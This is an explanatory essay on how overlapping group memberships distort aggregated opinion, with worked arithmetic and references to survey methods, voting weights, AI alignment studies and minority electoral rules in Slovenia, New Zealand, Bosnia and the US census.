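P(y) = Σ w(g) P(y | g)

The share of a population that gives answer *y* to a question, P(y), is the sum of w(g) × P(y | g) over all the groups, where w(g) is group *g*'s share of the population and P(y | g) is the share of that group that gives the answer. Statisticians call this a mixture. Suppose 70 per cent of a town lives north of the river and the rest lives south of it. If half of the northerners and a fifth of the southerners say yes, then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41, so 41 per cent of the town says yes.

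The formula works because each term is the share of the population that belongs to the group and says yes. If everyone belongs to exactly one group, adding the terms counts each yes once. But someone who belongs to two groups appears in two terms, and someone who belongs to none doesn't appear at all. When groups overlap, the weights can add up to more than one. Dividing them by their total makes them add up to one, but people in two groups still appear twice.

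Even when each person belongs to exactly one group, a correct total doesn't show that the figures for each group are correct. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical model that swaps the figures for two groups of equal size, 80 and 20 per cent. The total is 50 per cent either way. The total variation distance, a measure of error equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, is zero for the population but 0.6 for each group.

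In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in practice. Their method estimates a country's answers by combining a language model's predictions for demographic groups. They rebuilt the real answers of about 79 per cent of those groups from survey records. On a measure where zero means a perfect match, one version of the method was off by 0.21 for countries and 0.27 for the groups within them. Some of the group errors may have cancelled out when combined, although small samples would also raise the group figure.

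### A hundred people on three lists

Suppose a town has 100 adults, and a developer is deciding whether its AI assistant should mention Welsh-language Masses when someone asks what is on at the weekend. The developer uses three groups: Welsh speakers (L), Catholics (R), and everyone who is neither (M).

| | People | Saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| In M | 60 | 24 |
| Only in L | 10 | 0 |
| Only in R | 10 | 0 |
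| In both L and R | 20 | 20 |

If the developer counts each person once, 44 out of 100 say yes and the proposal fails. L and R each have 30 members, 20 of whom say yes. If the developer instead adds up the groups, it gets 64 yeses (24 + 20 + 20) from 120 members (60 + 30 + 30). That is 53 per cent, so the proposal passes, but only because 20 people were counted twice.

It is possible to work out exactly how much influence each person has. Let x(i) be 1 if person *i* says yes and 0 if she says no. Let n(g) be the number of people in group *g*, and W(g) the weight of that group in the result. If each group's position is the average of its members' answers, the result is

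Σ W(g) [Σ x(i) / n(g)] = Σ x(i) [Σ W(g) / n(g)]

Both sides add up the same terms, the left group by group and the right person by person. The bracket on the right is a person's influence, or how much the result rises if she changes her answer from no to yes. To calculate it, we divide each of her groups' weights by that group's size and add up the results.

When groups count by size, W(g) is n(g)/120, so each membership gives a person an influence of 1/120. The Welsh-speaking Catholics have two memberships each, and everyone else has one. If the three groups count equally, the differences are larger. A member of M has an influence of 1/180, someone in only L or only R has 1/90, and someone in both has 1/45, four times as much as a member of M. The result is then 58 per cent yes.

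Counting how many groups a person belongs to isn't enough to tell whether she has too much influence. If all groups count equally, someone whose only group has five members has more influence than someone in three groups of 100 members each.

Leaving out a group can distort the result as much as counting one twice. If the developer had listed only Welsh speakers and Catholics, 40 of the 60 memberships (67 per cent) would have belonged to people who said yes.

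### Groups that report only a majority position

Overlap can also take away people's influence. Suppose two groups of 30 share ten members, so there are 50 people in all. Those ten vote for a proposal and everyone else votes against it, so each group rejects it by 20 votes to ten. If the groups report only their majority positions, their reports leave out the views of a fifth of the people.

If the groups reported averages, the same ten people would have too much influence. A third of each group said yes, so the combined figure would be 33 per cent, although only 20 per cent of the people said yes. Whether belonging to two groups helps or harms someone therefore depends on what the groups report.

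Erasure can change the outcome. Suppose there is also a third group of 45 people, none of whom belong to the first two, and all of them say yes. Now 55 of 95 people are in favour, a majority that depends on the ten who belong to both of the first two groups. But the proposal still loses by two groups to one, as it would if the ten had said no. Weighting the groups by size doesn't help, because the two that say no have 60 members in total, counting the ten twice, and the third has 45. Adding the ten to another group wouldn't help either if its other members also outvoted them.

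### Counting each person once

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count each person in only one group. Survey researchers use a version of this method called screening. Lohr (2021) gives an example in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*. For the 1997 National Survey of America's Families, researchers dialled random telephone numbers, but about a fifth of families in poverty had no telephone. The researchers therefore drew a second sample by visiting homes. Interviewers asked whether each home had a telephone and gave the full interview only if it didn't, so no household could be in both samples.

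Only 1,488 of the 44,461 households interviewed came from the visits, but including them raised the estimated share of children living below twice the poverty line by about 3.6 percentage points. Screening prevented double counting, and the visits reached people the survey would otherwise have missed.

In the town, the developer could count the 20 Welsh-speaking Catholics only as Welsh speakers. Weighting the groups by size then gives the correct 44 per cent. But the Catholic group shrinks to ten people who all say no, although two-thirds of the town's Catholics say yes. Counting the 20 only as Catholics would misrepresent Welsh speakers in the same way. Either way, the developer would be choosing a main community for them, which Sen thinks people should do for themselves.

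The developer could instead divide each person between her groups, using membership weights that add up to one. If the 20 count half in each group, L has a weighted size of 20 (ten full members and 20 who count half) and ten yeses. R has the same size and the same number of yeses. The total is 24 + 10 + 10 = 44 out of 100.

For this, the developer only needs to know whether each respondent could also have come from the other list, as Lohr (2025) points out in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*. Names don't have to be matched across lists. But a wrong answer leads to a wrong weight. Suppose ten of the 20 don't mention being Catholic when the developer reaches them as Welsh speakers. They then count in full among Welsh speakers and by half among Catholics, and the result rises to 49 out of 105, or 47 per cent.

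Dividing people in this way can also make the groups irrelevant. Suppose that three conditions hold:

- Each person's membership weights m(i, g) add up to one.
- Each group's position is the weighted average of its members' answers.
- Groups count in proportion to their weighted size S(g), which is the sum of their members' weights.

If there are *N* people, the weighted sizes add up to *N*. A group's position is Σ m(i, g) x(i) / S(g), and the group counts for S(g)/N of the result. Multiplying these cancels S(g) and leaves Σ m(i, g) x(i) / N. Each person's weights sum to one, so adding up all the groups gives Σ x(i) / N, the plain average of everyone's answers.

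Under these conditions, it doesn't matter how the developer divides people between groups, or which groups are on the list, as long as everyone belongs to at least one. The developer could skip the groups and average the individuals. Groups affect the result only if at least one condition fails. The town shows what happens when the groups count equally instead of by size:

| How the 20 people count | Yes, groups weighted by size | Yes, groups weighted equally |
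|---|---|---|
| Fully in L and fully in R | 53% | 58% |
| Only in L | 44% | 36% |
| Half in L and half in R | 44% | 47% |
| As a separate fourth group | 44% | 35% |

All three repairs give the same answer in the first column. In the second, they differ by up to 12 percentage points, so a developer who wants groups to count equally has to defend a particular way of dividing people between groups. Counting someone as half a member of each of two groups is simple but arbitrary. Survey statisticians can choose the split that gives the most precise estimate, which makes sense for estimating a total, but that split doesn't depend on whether someone feels more Welsh or more Catholic.

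In *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations*, Riday, Shajalal and Stevens (2026) propose dividing a person's standing among their groups, such as a legislator's two committees, based on how people work together. For each pair of people, they subtract what each achieves alone from what the two achieve together. A person's score in a group is the sum of these figures for their pairings with every other member. The score can be negative if the person mostly duplicates other people's work.

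Dividing each score by the total doesn't work when some scores are negative. Scores of 3 and −1, for example, would give shares of 150 per cent and −50 per cent. Riday and colleagues prove that no other common denominator works, because it would have to be positive for the group with the positive score and negative for the other. They instead use the softmax function, which makes each group's share positive and proportional to *e* raised to the power β times its score.

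They prove that softmax is the only method that meets their conditions, but the proof doesn't determine the value of β. With scores of 3 and −1, the shares are 98 and 2 per cent if β is 1, but 73 and 27 per cent if β is 0.25. The method also measures collaboration, which suits committees better than religions. A woman who never helps at her parish may still regard being Catholic as the most important thing about her.

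### Counting every combination separately

Treating the 20 Welsh-speaking Catholics as a separate group avoids dividing anyone between groups. The intersection cells form a partition, so the mixture formula works. In the lists, support looks broad in both groups because two-thirds of Welsh speakers and two-thirds of Catholics are in favour, but the cells show that everyone in favour belongs to both.

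If each combination of attributes is a separate cell, ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 cells, so a consultation with 1,000 participants would average fewer than one person per cell. Many cells would be empty, and a developer who weighted the others equally would give a lone respondent as much influence as a cell of 50 people.

Often nobody knows how large the cells are, either. A census might publish the number of Welsh speakers and the number of Catholics but not the number who are both. Wu, Chen and colleagues faced this problem across many countries and multiplied the separate shares, which assumes that the attributes are independent. In the town, 30 per cent speak Welsh and 30 per cent are Catholic, so this method would put 9 per cent in both groups instead of the actual 20, and 49 per cent in neither instead of 60. Even if the developer knew the exact level of support in each cell,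 it would estimate overall support at 29 per cent instead of 44.

Wu, Chen and colleagues say their products do not recover the true sizes. They also use a language model to remove combinations that seem implausible, and acknowledge that this can exclude real minorities.

*Raking* is a common way to correct a sample using only each group's separate total. Suppose a survey of the town reaches 100 people: 16 speak Welsh but aren't Catholic, 16 are Catholic but don't speak Welsh, four are both, and 64 are neither. Each group makes up 20 per cent of the sample, but the developer knows that each should make up 30 per cent. Raking adjusts everyone's weight until Welsh speakers make up 30 per cent, then does the same for Catholics, and repeats the two steps until both totals are right.

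Here, raking ends with 9 per cent of people in both groups and 49 per cent in neither, the same wrong sizes that multiplication gave. If the respondents in each cell answer as everyone in that cell would, the survey's unweighted estimate is about 30 per cent yes. Raking makes both group totals match the census but lowers the estimate to about 29 per cent, slightly further from the truth. If the developer also knew that 20 per cent of the town was in both groups, adjusting the cells to their true sizes, which is called poststratification, would give 44 per cent.

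*Multilevel regression with poststratification* deals with cells that contain few respondents. A statistical model predicts each cell's answer from attributes such as language, religion, age and region. It relies mostly on the cell's own respondents when there are many of them, and more on people who share some of their attributes when there are few. The developer then weights each prediction by the cell's true size.

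This method avoids double counting because each person belongs to exactly one cell, but unlike raking, it requires the true size of every cell. It is also weakest when a combination of attributes matters most. In the town, Welsh speakers who aren't Catholic all say no, as do Catholics who don't speak Welsh. A model that gave each attribute a separate effect would predict that people with both also say no. It could include an extra effect for the combination, but with only four respondents in that cell, it might treat much of their agreement as chance. Relying more on other people's answers reduces the influence of those four respondents on the estimate for their own cell.

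*Demographic Pluralism* replaces the respondents with perspectives written by a language model. Wu, Chen and colleagues average the perspectives within each cell before combining the cells, so that generating more text about a group doesn't increase its influence. They then compare weighting the cells by estimated size, weighting them equally, and giving smaller cells more weight.

Equal weights came closest to the real national answers overall. This is surprising because a country's answers are by definition the size-weighted sum of its groups' answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by size gave the worse predictions more influence. The gain from equal weights was small. With one of the four models they tested, the distance from the real answers was 0.2835 with size weights and 0.2757 with equal weights. They warn that equal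 weighting is not "a universal fairness rule", and the result is no reason to prefer it when people's own answers are available.

### Square-root weights

When each group casts a single block vote, counting groups equally favours small groups, while counting them by size may favour large ones. As a compromise, Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 that a group's voting power be proportional to the square root of its population.

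The rule is based on how often one vote decides an outcome. If everyone votes independently, as if by tossing a coin, the chance that one vote is decisive is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, according to *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011). A voter in a group four times as large is therefore half as likely to decide how her group votes. The rule compensates by giving the larger group twice the power.

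Kirsch, in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, derives the square-root rule by asking which weights bring a council's vote closest to a popular vote. He finds that a group's weight should be proportional to its expected margin, the number of members on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. This margin is the net number of people the group's delegate speaks for. If people vote by tossing coins, the average margin is about eight in a group of 100 and about 80 in a group of 10,000, so a group 100 times as large should get ten times the weight.

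But people in the same community share beliefs, so their votes aren't independent like coin tosses. Kirsch gives the example of a country with a strong Catholic majority, where voters may largely agree about abortion but not about speed limits. If the strength of such common beliefs doesn't depend on the group's size, the expected margin grows in proportion to the population, and so should the weight. The same is true when voters copy the majority around them strongly enough. If common beliefs are weaker in larger groups, the right weight can lie anywhere between proportional to the square root of the population and proportional to the population itself.

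This matters for value communities because shared values define them. Members will mostly agree on questions about those values, so Kirsch's argument supports weighting the groups by size. The same community might need to be weighted by the square root of its size on questions unrelated to its values.

Square-root weights do not prevent double counting. Kirsch assumes that people in different groups vote independently, which cannot be true if some people belong to more than one group. In the town, M votes no as a block, while L and R vote yes. If each group's vote is weighted by its size, the result is a tie, 60 to 60. With square-root weights, yes wins by about 11 to 7.7, although 56 of the 100 people say no.

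### Groups that think alike

Weyl and colleagues draw on Penrose to describe a method of funding projects that gives larger subgroups less than proportional weight because their members' errors are correlated. Kirsch, by contrast, treats agreement within a group as a reason to give a large group more than its square-root weight.

They disagree because they are using votes for different purposes. Kirsch wants the result to match what people want, so a thousand people who think alike should still count as a thousand. Someone who treats votes as evidence about which project is best might reasonably give less weight to a thousand people who read the same newsletter, since they may all be repeating one mistake. A developer who asks people what they value is using their answers as Kirsch does, while one who asks which medical advice is accurate is closer to treating the answers as evidence.

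The funding method is a revision of *quadratic funding*, which subsidises projects according to how many people support them. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If 20 people give £1 each, the project gets £400 (20²), but if one person gives £20, it gets only £20. This rewards broad support, but it also rewards people who coordinate. In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) proposed versions that resist collusion by taking account of the groups donors belong to.

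Miller, Weyl and Kanich examine a crowdfunding platform that had used quadratic funding in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025). They argue that the original formula caused problems because it treated donors as isolated and selfish, and they present a "connection-oriented" alternative. An earlier workshop paper, *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024), suggests that the approach could be used for public decisions in general, including decisions about AI alignment.

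Overlap matters here too. Suppose a simplified formula adds up the contributions within each group before taking square roots. If the 20 donors are all in one group, the project gets only £20. If all 20 belong to the same two groups, counting them fully in both gives (√20 + √20)² = £80. Counting them half in each gives (√10 + √10)² = £40, still twice the amount for one group. Membership weights that add up to one aren't enough to prevent double counting when the formula uses square roots, so it also has to discount groups that share members.

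### Splitting and merging groups

If groups count equally, people can gain influence by splitting their group. In the town, giving M, L and R equal weights produced 58 per cent yes. Suppose M divides by age into four groups of 15, each with six people who say yes. There are now six groups, and M's former members hold two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third. Although nobody has changed their mind, the result falls to 49 per cent and the proposal fails.

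Square-root weights reduce the advantage of splitting a group but don't eliminate it. A group of 100 has a weight of 10, while four groups of 25 have a combined weight of 20.

Only weighting by size entirely removes the incentive to split or merge groups. Suppose a group's weight depends only on how many people it contains, and splitting never changes the total weight. A group of *n* people could split into *n* groups of one, so it must have *n* times the weight of a single person, which is weighting by size. If each person is in one group and each group reports its members' average, the result is the plain average of all individuals. So under these conditions, a developer who wants groups to affect the result has to accept a rule that rewards people for splitting or merging them.

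If all of a group's votes follow its majority, splitting the group can gain votes for one side even when groups are weighted by size. Suppose the 60 members of group M oppose a proposal by 36 to 24, so all 60 votes count against it. If M is split into a group of 40 that includes all 24 supporters and a group of 20 opponents, the larger group supports the proposal by 24 to 16. M's former members then contribute 40 votes in favour and 20 against.

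A developer can discourage splitting by merging groups that are nearly the same. Kumar, Swaminathan Xavier Prince and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this similarity in *Finding Common Ground*, a study of "starter packs" on the social network Bluesky, which are lists of accounts that users put together around an interest, place or profession. Since many users create similar packs, two people who appear together in five packs may share far fewer than five communities.

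The method compares the names and descriptions of the packs and gives each pair of packs a distance, which is zero if their meanings are identical. It then merges the packs step by step, starting with the closest. The effective number of communities is one plus the sum of the merge distances. Suppose two people share two packs for cyclists and one for linguists. If the cycling packs merge at 0.1 and the linguists' pack joins them at 0.9, the two people share 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2 communities. On average, pairs of people who shared eight packs had fewer than five distinct communities in common.

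Kumar and colleagues also found that, among pairs of people who shared the same number of packs, those whose packs were more distinct used more similar vocabulary. This suggests that a near-duplicate label adds less information about a person than a new one, although the study covered only posts in English by fairly active users. The study measured what pairs of people have in common, not political influence, but a developer could use the same calculation to judge how many separate communities a list contains.

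Merging can also remove distinctions that matter. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their count discounts nested communities, such as cyclists in Brooklyn and cyclists in New York. Two congregations that split over doctrine might describe themselves in almost the same words, so comparing descriptions could merge them. Comparing members instead could merge communities that are plainly different, such as Welsh speakers (L) and Catholics (R), because half of the people in L or R belong to both.

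A similar problem arises with the answers that people compare when developers train a model. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that adding near-copies of an answer can significantly change the reward model that a standard method learns. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the copies can also change how likely the trained model is to give any answer of that type. Procaccia and colleagues correct this by weighting answers according to how similar they are to others. Their guarantee covers only copies of answers, so a developer who used it could still count two versions of the same community separately.

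### Extra weight as a deliberate choice

The developer in the town might decide that Welsh-speaking Catholics should count double because the question concerns their own church services. The result would be 24 + 40 = 64 out of 80 + 40 = 120, or 53 per cent yes, the same figure the developer got by adding up the groups without noticing that they overlapped.

Deliberate and accidental extra weight look the same in the arithmetic, but changing the list of groups can distinguish them. If the developer merged Welsh speakers and Catholics into one group, the accidental extra weight would vanish and the result would return to 44 per cent. A deliberate extra weight would remain, because the reason for it would still apply. The reason might be that the decision affects these people more, that a permanent majority outvotes them, or that earlier decisions excluded them. The developer should be able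 to state the reason, choose the size of the weight before seeing the result, and give the same weight to anyone else to whom the reason applies.

Governments sometimes openly agree to give people unequal weight. Kirsch notes that under the Treaty of Nice, Malta had three votes in the Council of the European Union for about 400,000 people, while Germany had 29 for more than 82 million. Malta therefore had about 21 times as many votes per person. Governments chose this weighting deliberately and did not count the Maltese twice by mistake, though one can object that it was too generous to Malta. Some methods for training models likewise give priority to the group the model serves worst, and Polis favours statements with support in every opinion group.

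Extra weight can also hurt members of the favoured group who disagree with its majority. If Catholics count double as a bloc, for example, all the extra votes go to the view most Catholics hold. Giving the extra weight to each member and counting their answers individually avoids this.

A developer who only wants to understand a small group better doesn't need to give it more influence. The American family survey sought out many poor families, aiming for the equivalent of about 800 poor children in each of 13 states, so that its figures for them would be reliable. Researchers who do this can then give those families less weight in national totals, so that they count only in proportion to their true share of the population. Similarly, a developer could interview every Welsh-speaking Catholic in the town and still count each once.

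## How voting laws and censuses have treated overlapping membership

Slovenia deliberately gives members of two minorities an extra vote. Under its constitution (Slovenia, 1991), the Italian and Hungarian communities each elect one of the 90 deputies in the National Assembly, and the rest represent the whole country. A registered member of either community votes for its deputy and also votes in the general election. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reported that no other country granted this kind of double vote at the time (*Report on Dual Voting for Persons Belonging to National Minorities*, 2008).

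Governments have handled overlapping membership differently. New Zealand asks Māori voters to choose one of two electoral rolls, Bosnia and Herzegovina reserves its highest offices for members of three peoples, and the United States census counts people in every racial group they mark.

### The double vote in Slovenia

The 2002 census allows a rough estimate of the second vote's value. *Minderheitenschutz im östlichen Europa*, a study of minority protection in eastern Europe by Marko, Geistlinger and Baltic, reports that about 3,760 of Slovenia's 1.96 million residents had Italian as their mother tongue, and about 0.39 per cent, or some 7,700 people, had Hungarian. The 88 general deputies represent everybody, at about 22,300 residents each. If we add up a person's share in each deputy she helps to elect, as with the overlapping groups in the Welsh town, an Italian has about seven times the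 influence of a Slovene, and a Hungarian about four times. The Italian and Hungarian deputies can also veto laws that concern only their communities' constitutional rights and position.

Slovenia's Constitutional Court upheld the double vote in 1998, in case U-I-283/94. According to the Venice Commission, the court found the double vote compatible with equality because treaties with Italy and Hungary enshrined it. Slovenia reported to the Council of Europe in about 1999 that the 1975 Treaty of Osimo obliged Italy and Yugoslavia to maintain their minorities' existing protection, and that a 1992 agreement with Hungary covered matters such as education, culture and the media.

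Treaties can explain why the government has obligations to Hungarians that it does not have to Croats. They are a weaker explanation of why it should meet those obligations by giving Hungarians a second vote, because a reserved seat might have satisfied the treaties even if the people who voted for it had given up their general vote.

The Venice Commission has a better argument. With only one vote, a Hungarian would have to choose between electing the Hungarian deputy and helping to decide which party governs. Two votes let her do both, which may help a small minority join in national politics after a period of repression. Even so, the commission accepts double voting only as an exception, when the minority is small, the arrangement is temporary, and no measure fairer to other voters could achieve the same aim.

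It mentions several such measures, including a lower electoral threshold for minority parties. Another is to give the reserved seat to the minority candidate who wins proportionally the most support while standing for an ordinary national party. Candidates, but not voters, would then have to declare their identity.

Slovenia has trouble meeting the condition that the arrangement be temporary, because its constitution entitles the two communities to their deputies "always". Parliament could keep the seats and end the second vote, but the article that guarantees the seats sets no date for ending that vote.

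In Slovenia, each national community largely decides who may vote for its deputy. The country's law on electoral registers (1992) created a separate register for these voters, which a commission submits under the community's seal. The Constitutional Court objected in 1998 that the law gave the commissions no criteria for deciding who belonged. Without criteria, a commission could turn someone away because it disliked her politics, and she would struggle to prove that it had made a mistake. The constitution lets everyone identify freely with a national community, so a person could be counted as Italian in the census without being on the register.

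Declared identity can change with circumstances too. In 1953, after mass emigration and expulsions, only 854 people in Slovenia called themselves Italian. The number rose to more than 3,000 by 1961, was down to 2,187 in 1981, and was back to about its 1961 level in 1991. Marko and colleagues think the last increase came mainly from people who had called themselves Yugoslavs in the 1970s and 1980s and then returned to an earlier identity. The 2002 census no longer asked about "Yugoslavs", so anyone who still felt Yugoslav had to choose another answer or give none.

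Slovenia's largest minorities get no reserved seat. In 2002, almost 158,000 people, or 8 per cent of the population, had Serbian, Croatian or another language of the former Yugoslavia as their mother tongue, about fourteen times as many as had Italian or Hungarian. The constitution reserves its special rights for communities it calls *autochthonous*, meaning roughly that they have long lived in the area, but Marko and colleagues find no legal definition of the word. They suggest more than three generations of settlement. Many scholars think that the Roma qualify, but the drafters removed the word from the article on the Roma shortly before they adopted the constitution. The *Local Elections Act* gives Roma voters a separate register in municipal elections, but they have no deputy of their own in the National Assembly.

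According to *Should Slovenia change its model of minority protection?*, other groups that want constitutional recognition most often ask for guaranteed deputies like those of the Italians and Hungarians. Each new seat would make it harder to defend excluding the next group. Croatia compromised with a 2003 law under which some minorities share a representative. Serbs elected three deputies and Italians and Hungarians one each, while twelve minorities, including Roma, Germans, Jews and Turks, together elected one. The law includes all twelve, but the combined votes of the other eleven could easily defeat a Roma voter's choice.

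A member of a recognised community can also lose her say within it. On Slovenian municipal councils, a community's representatives must get the consent of its governing body before voting on its affairs. Marko and colleagues quote Maria Poszonec, who described the Hungarian community as above party politics and thought that party disputes would endanger it. A Hungarian who disagrees with the community's leaders thus has few ways to show it when she votes as a Hungarian. Her general vote gives her another way to express her politics, which is perhaps the strongest reason for letting her keep it.

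### Choosing one roll in New Zealand

New Zealand has separate Māori seats in Parliament but does not give anyone a second vote for them. Voters of Māori descent choose either the Māori roll or the general roll when they first enrol, as the Electoral Commission explained in *Look out for your Māori Electoral Option pack* (2026). They can change later, except in the three months before an election. The choice determines which local contest they vote in. Everyone on either roll also casts one party vote, and these votes count equally across the country.

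The number of Māori seats depends partly on how many people choose the Māori roll. For the election on 7 November 2026, there are seven Māori electorates and 64 general ones, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Push to boost Māori enrolment as roll campaign gets underway* (2026). Because the number of seats adjusts with enrolment, joining the smaller roll doesn't give a voter more influence, apart from small differences caused by rounding and by population changes between boundary reviews. Parliament created four Māori seats in 1867 and kept the number at four until the 1990s regardless of the Māori population, which generally left Māori with less than their share of seats.

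The New Zealand rule puts into practice the idea of counting each person in only one group, but it lets the person choose the group. This meets much of Sen's demand that people decide for themselves which affiliation matters. A Māori nurse who cares more about who represents her town than about who represents Māori can choose the general roll without denying that she is Māori.

Many people use this freedom. Until 2023 they could switch rolls only once every five or six years (RNZ, 2025). Between April 2023 and early August 2026, 45,572 voters moved to the Māori roll and 28,630 moved the other way, according to The Spinoff's *There are more Māori on the Māori roll than ever* (2026). By then, 55 per cent of voters of Māori descent were on the Māori roll. Movement within 2026 was more balanced. Waatea News' *Māori Roll Changes Could Shape Election 2026 as Enrolment Deadline Nears* (2026) reported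 5,113 moves to the general roll and 4,731 to the Māori roll during the year's campaign. Some of these voters may simply have wanted to vote where the contest was closer.

The choice of roll is therefore a poor measure of who is Māori, and the two rolls also differ by age. Molyneux (2026) reports in *More than half of Māori voters now on Māori electoral roll* that nearly 58 per cent of Māori aged 18 to 24 were on the Māori roll, while those aged 65 and over tended to choose the general roll. Using the Māori roll as a sample of Māori opinion would therefore underrepresent older people.

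Māori who choose the general roll keep their vote but no longer count towards the number of Māori seats. Their local votes cannot be distinguished from everyone else's in the results. A voter who wants to support both a Māori and a general representative locally has to choose between them, a choice the Slovenian system avoids. Other minorities, such as Samoan or Chinese New Zealanders, have no separate roll to choose.

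### Offices reserved for three peoples in Bosnia and Herzegovina

The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina, which was part of the 1995 peace agreement that ended the war there, divides the presidency among one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. It also gives each of these "constituent peoples" five of the fifteen seats in the House of Peoples, the upper house of parliament. Everyone else is classed as "Others" and can hold none of these posts.

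The three peoples have equal weight, although in the 2013 census about half of the population identified as Bosniak, 31 per cent as Serb and 15 per cent as Croat. A Croat therefore has more weight than a Bosniak, at least formally. Weighting the peoples by size would have let the largest group outvote the others, which many who had fought the war feared.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged the rules at the European Court of Human Rights. The Venice Commission (2008) submitted a brief on the central issue, whether the constitution and electoral law could bar people from standing for election because they belonged to none of the three peoples.

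In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the Court ruled that they could not. It reasoned that ethnic discrimination is a form of racial discrimination, so a government needs very strong grounds for it. The Court accepted that the rules had at first served a legitimate aim. The constitution was part of a settlement meant to stop a brutal war, and peace required the agreement of the three peoples who had fought it. This could explain why no one else took part in the negotiations, but the Court did not treat it as a permanent justification for the rules.

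By 2009 the situation had improved. Bosnia had joined the Council of Europe in 2002 and had promised to review its electoral rules with the commission's help. The Court objected to the total exclusion of the Others from these offices, and said that a country can share power between communities without this. It did not require Bosnia to abandon power-sharing, and it accepted that the country might not yet be ready for simple majority rule.

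Bosnian law lets people declare their own ethnicity and sets no test of language, religion or acceptance by other members of the group. Sejdić and Finci could in principle have stood for office by calling themselves Bosniaks. Individuals could decide which people they belonged to, but the constitution limited which peoples counted, and it did not include the ones the two men identified with.

The Court extended its reasoning in two later cases. In *Zornić* (2014), it ruled for a woman who declined to identify with any of the three peoples and wanted to stand simply as a citizen. In *Pilav* (2016), it ruled for a Bosniak who lived in Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of the country, where only a Serb could stand for the presidency. Although Pilav belonged to one of the favoured peoples, he could not be elected unless he moved to the other part, the Federation. The rule depended on both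 ethnicity and residence, so a count of eligible Bosniaks would not have included him.

Voters in the Federation elect the Bosniak and Croat members of the presidency, and each voter may vote for a candidate from either people. Bosniaks outnumber Croats there, so they can decide who holds the Croat seat, and many Croat politicians complain that this has happened. New Zealand has the reverse arrangement, in which Māori electorates restrict who may vote but, since 1967, not who may stand.

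In 2022, Slaven Kovačević, who lived in the Federation, brought a case arguing that the ethnic and territorial rules together prevented him from voting for the candidates he preferred. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog on the Court's decisions, notes that his case concerned the right to vote, whereas the earlier ones concerned the right to stand for election. A Chamber of seven judges found in his favour in 2023, but the case then went to the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation.

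On 25 June 2025 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights declared the application in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) inadmissible. According to the summary printed with the judgment, a voter must show a sufficiently direct link between the rules and harm to himself. The judges considered the complaint a general attack on the constitutional system and found that the applicant had abused the right to apply to the Court.

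Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Joseph Marko, who contributed to the Venice Commission's brief in the earlier case, criticised the ruling on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers. A reply there, *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights* (2025), defends the finding of abuse and argues that he left out important context. The Grand Chamber rejected the application without deciding whether the rules discriminate, so its ruling does not reverse *Sejdić and Finci*. But it does make it harder for voters to challenge the rules. A person barred from office can point to that office, but millions of voters share the loss of a wider choice of candidates, so it is difficult for any one of them to claim it as a personal injury.

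### People who mark several races on the United States census

A census can count the same person in several tables, whereas a seat in parliament can go to only one person. Americans choose their own race from categories set by the government, and since the 2000 census they have been able to mark more than one. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that sets standards for federal statistics, made this change in its *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997). It rejected a single "multiracial" box, which would have hidden people's backgrounds, and split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into two categories.

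The Census Bureau then reports each race in two ways. The "alone" figure includes people who marked only that race. The "alone or in combination" figure includes everyone who marked it, whatever else they marked. The results of the 2020 census, the latest full count, were as follows:

| Race | Alone (millions) | Alone or in combination (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 204.3 | 235.4 |
| Black or African American | 41.1 | 46.9 |
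| American Indian or Alaska Native | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| Asian | 19.9 | 24.0 |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Some other race | 27.9 | 49.9 |
| Two or more races | 33.8 | |
| Sum | 331.4 | 367.5 |

The first column counts each person once, so it adds up to the population. The second adds up to 36 million more because it counts people once for each race they marked. This is harmless as long as nobody uses the rows as shares of a whole. Each row is still a correct count of one group, such as people who consider themselves at least partly Asian.

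The choice of column most affects the count of American Indians and Alaska Natives. Their number is more than two and a half times as large in the second column, because most people who marked this race also marked another. Studying only the "alone" group would leave out about six million people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, while using the wider group would include many people whose connection with a tribe may be distant. Tribal governments keep their own rolls and decide who is a citizen, so the census figure does not show how large those political communities are.

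Counts of overlapping groups are also sensitive to small changes in method. The census counted 9 million people as having two or more races in 2010 and 33.8 million in 2020. The Census Bureau attributed the difference largely to a new question design and changes in how it processed answers, including write-ins, and partly to real demographic change. Many people therefore moved into the multiracial total without changing how they saw themselves.

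### Allocating people to one race for civil-rights enforcement

Agencies that enforce civil-rights law often need to compare groups, for example to see whether an employer hires fewer Black applicants than white ones. In 2000 the Office of Management and Budget issued a bulletin telling them how to count people who had marked more than one race. Someone who marked white and one minority race counted as a member of the minority. If someone who marked two or more minority races filed an individual complaint, the agency had to count her under the race she said the discrimination was based on. If the agency was looking for a pattern of discrimination across many people, it had to repeat the analysis, counting people who marked several minority races in each of those groups in turn.

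This suited the purpose of the law. An employer who discriminates against Black applicants is unlikely to make an exception for one with a white mother, so leaving that applicant out of the Black group could hide the discrimination. The rule enlarged the minority groups in the comparison but gave no one an extra vote. It did not describe how the applicant saw herself, and it would be a bad way to decide whose values she shares, because it ignores one of her two answers.

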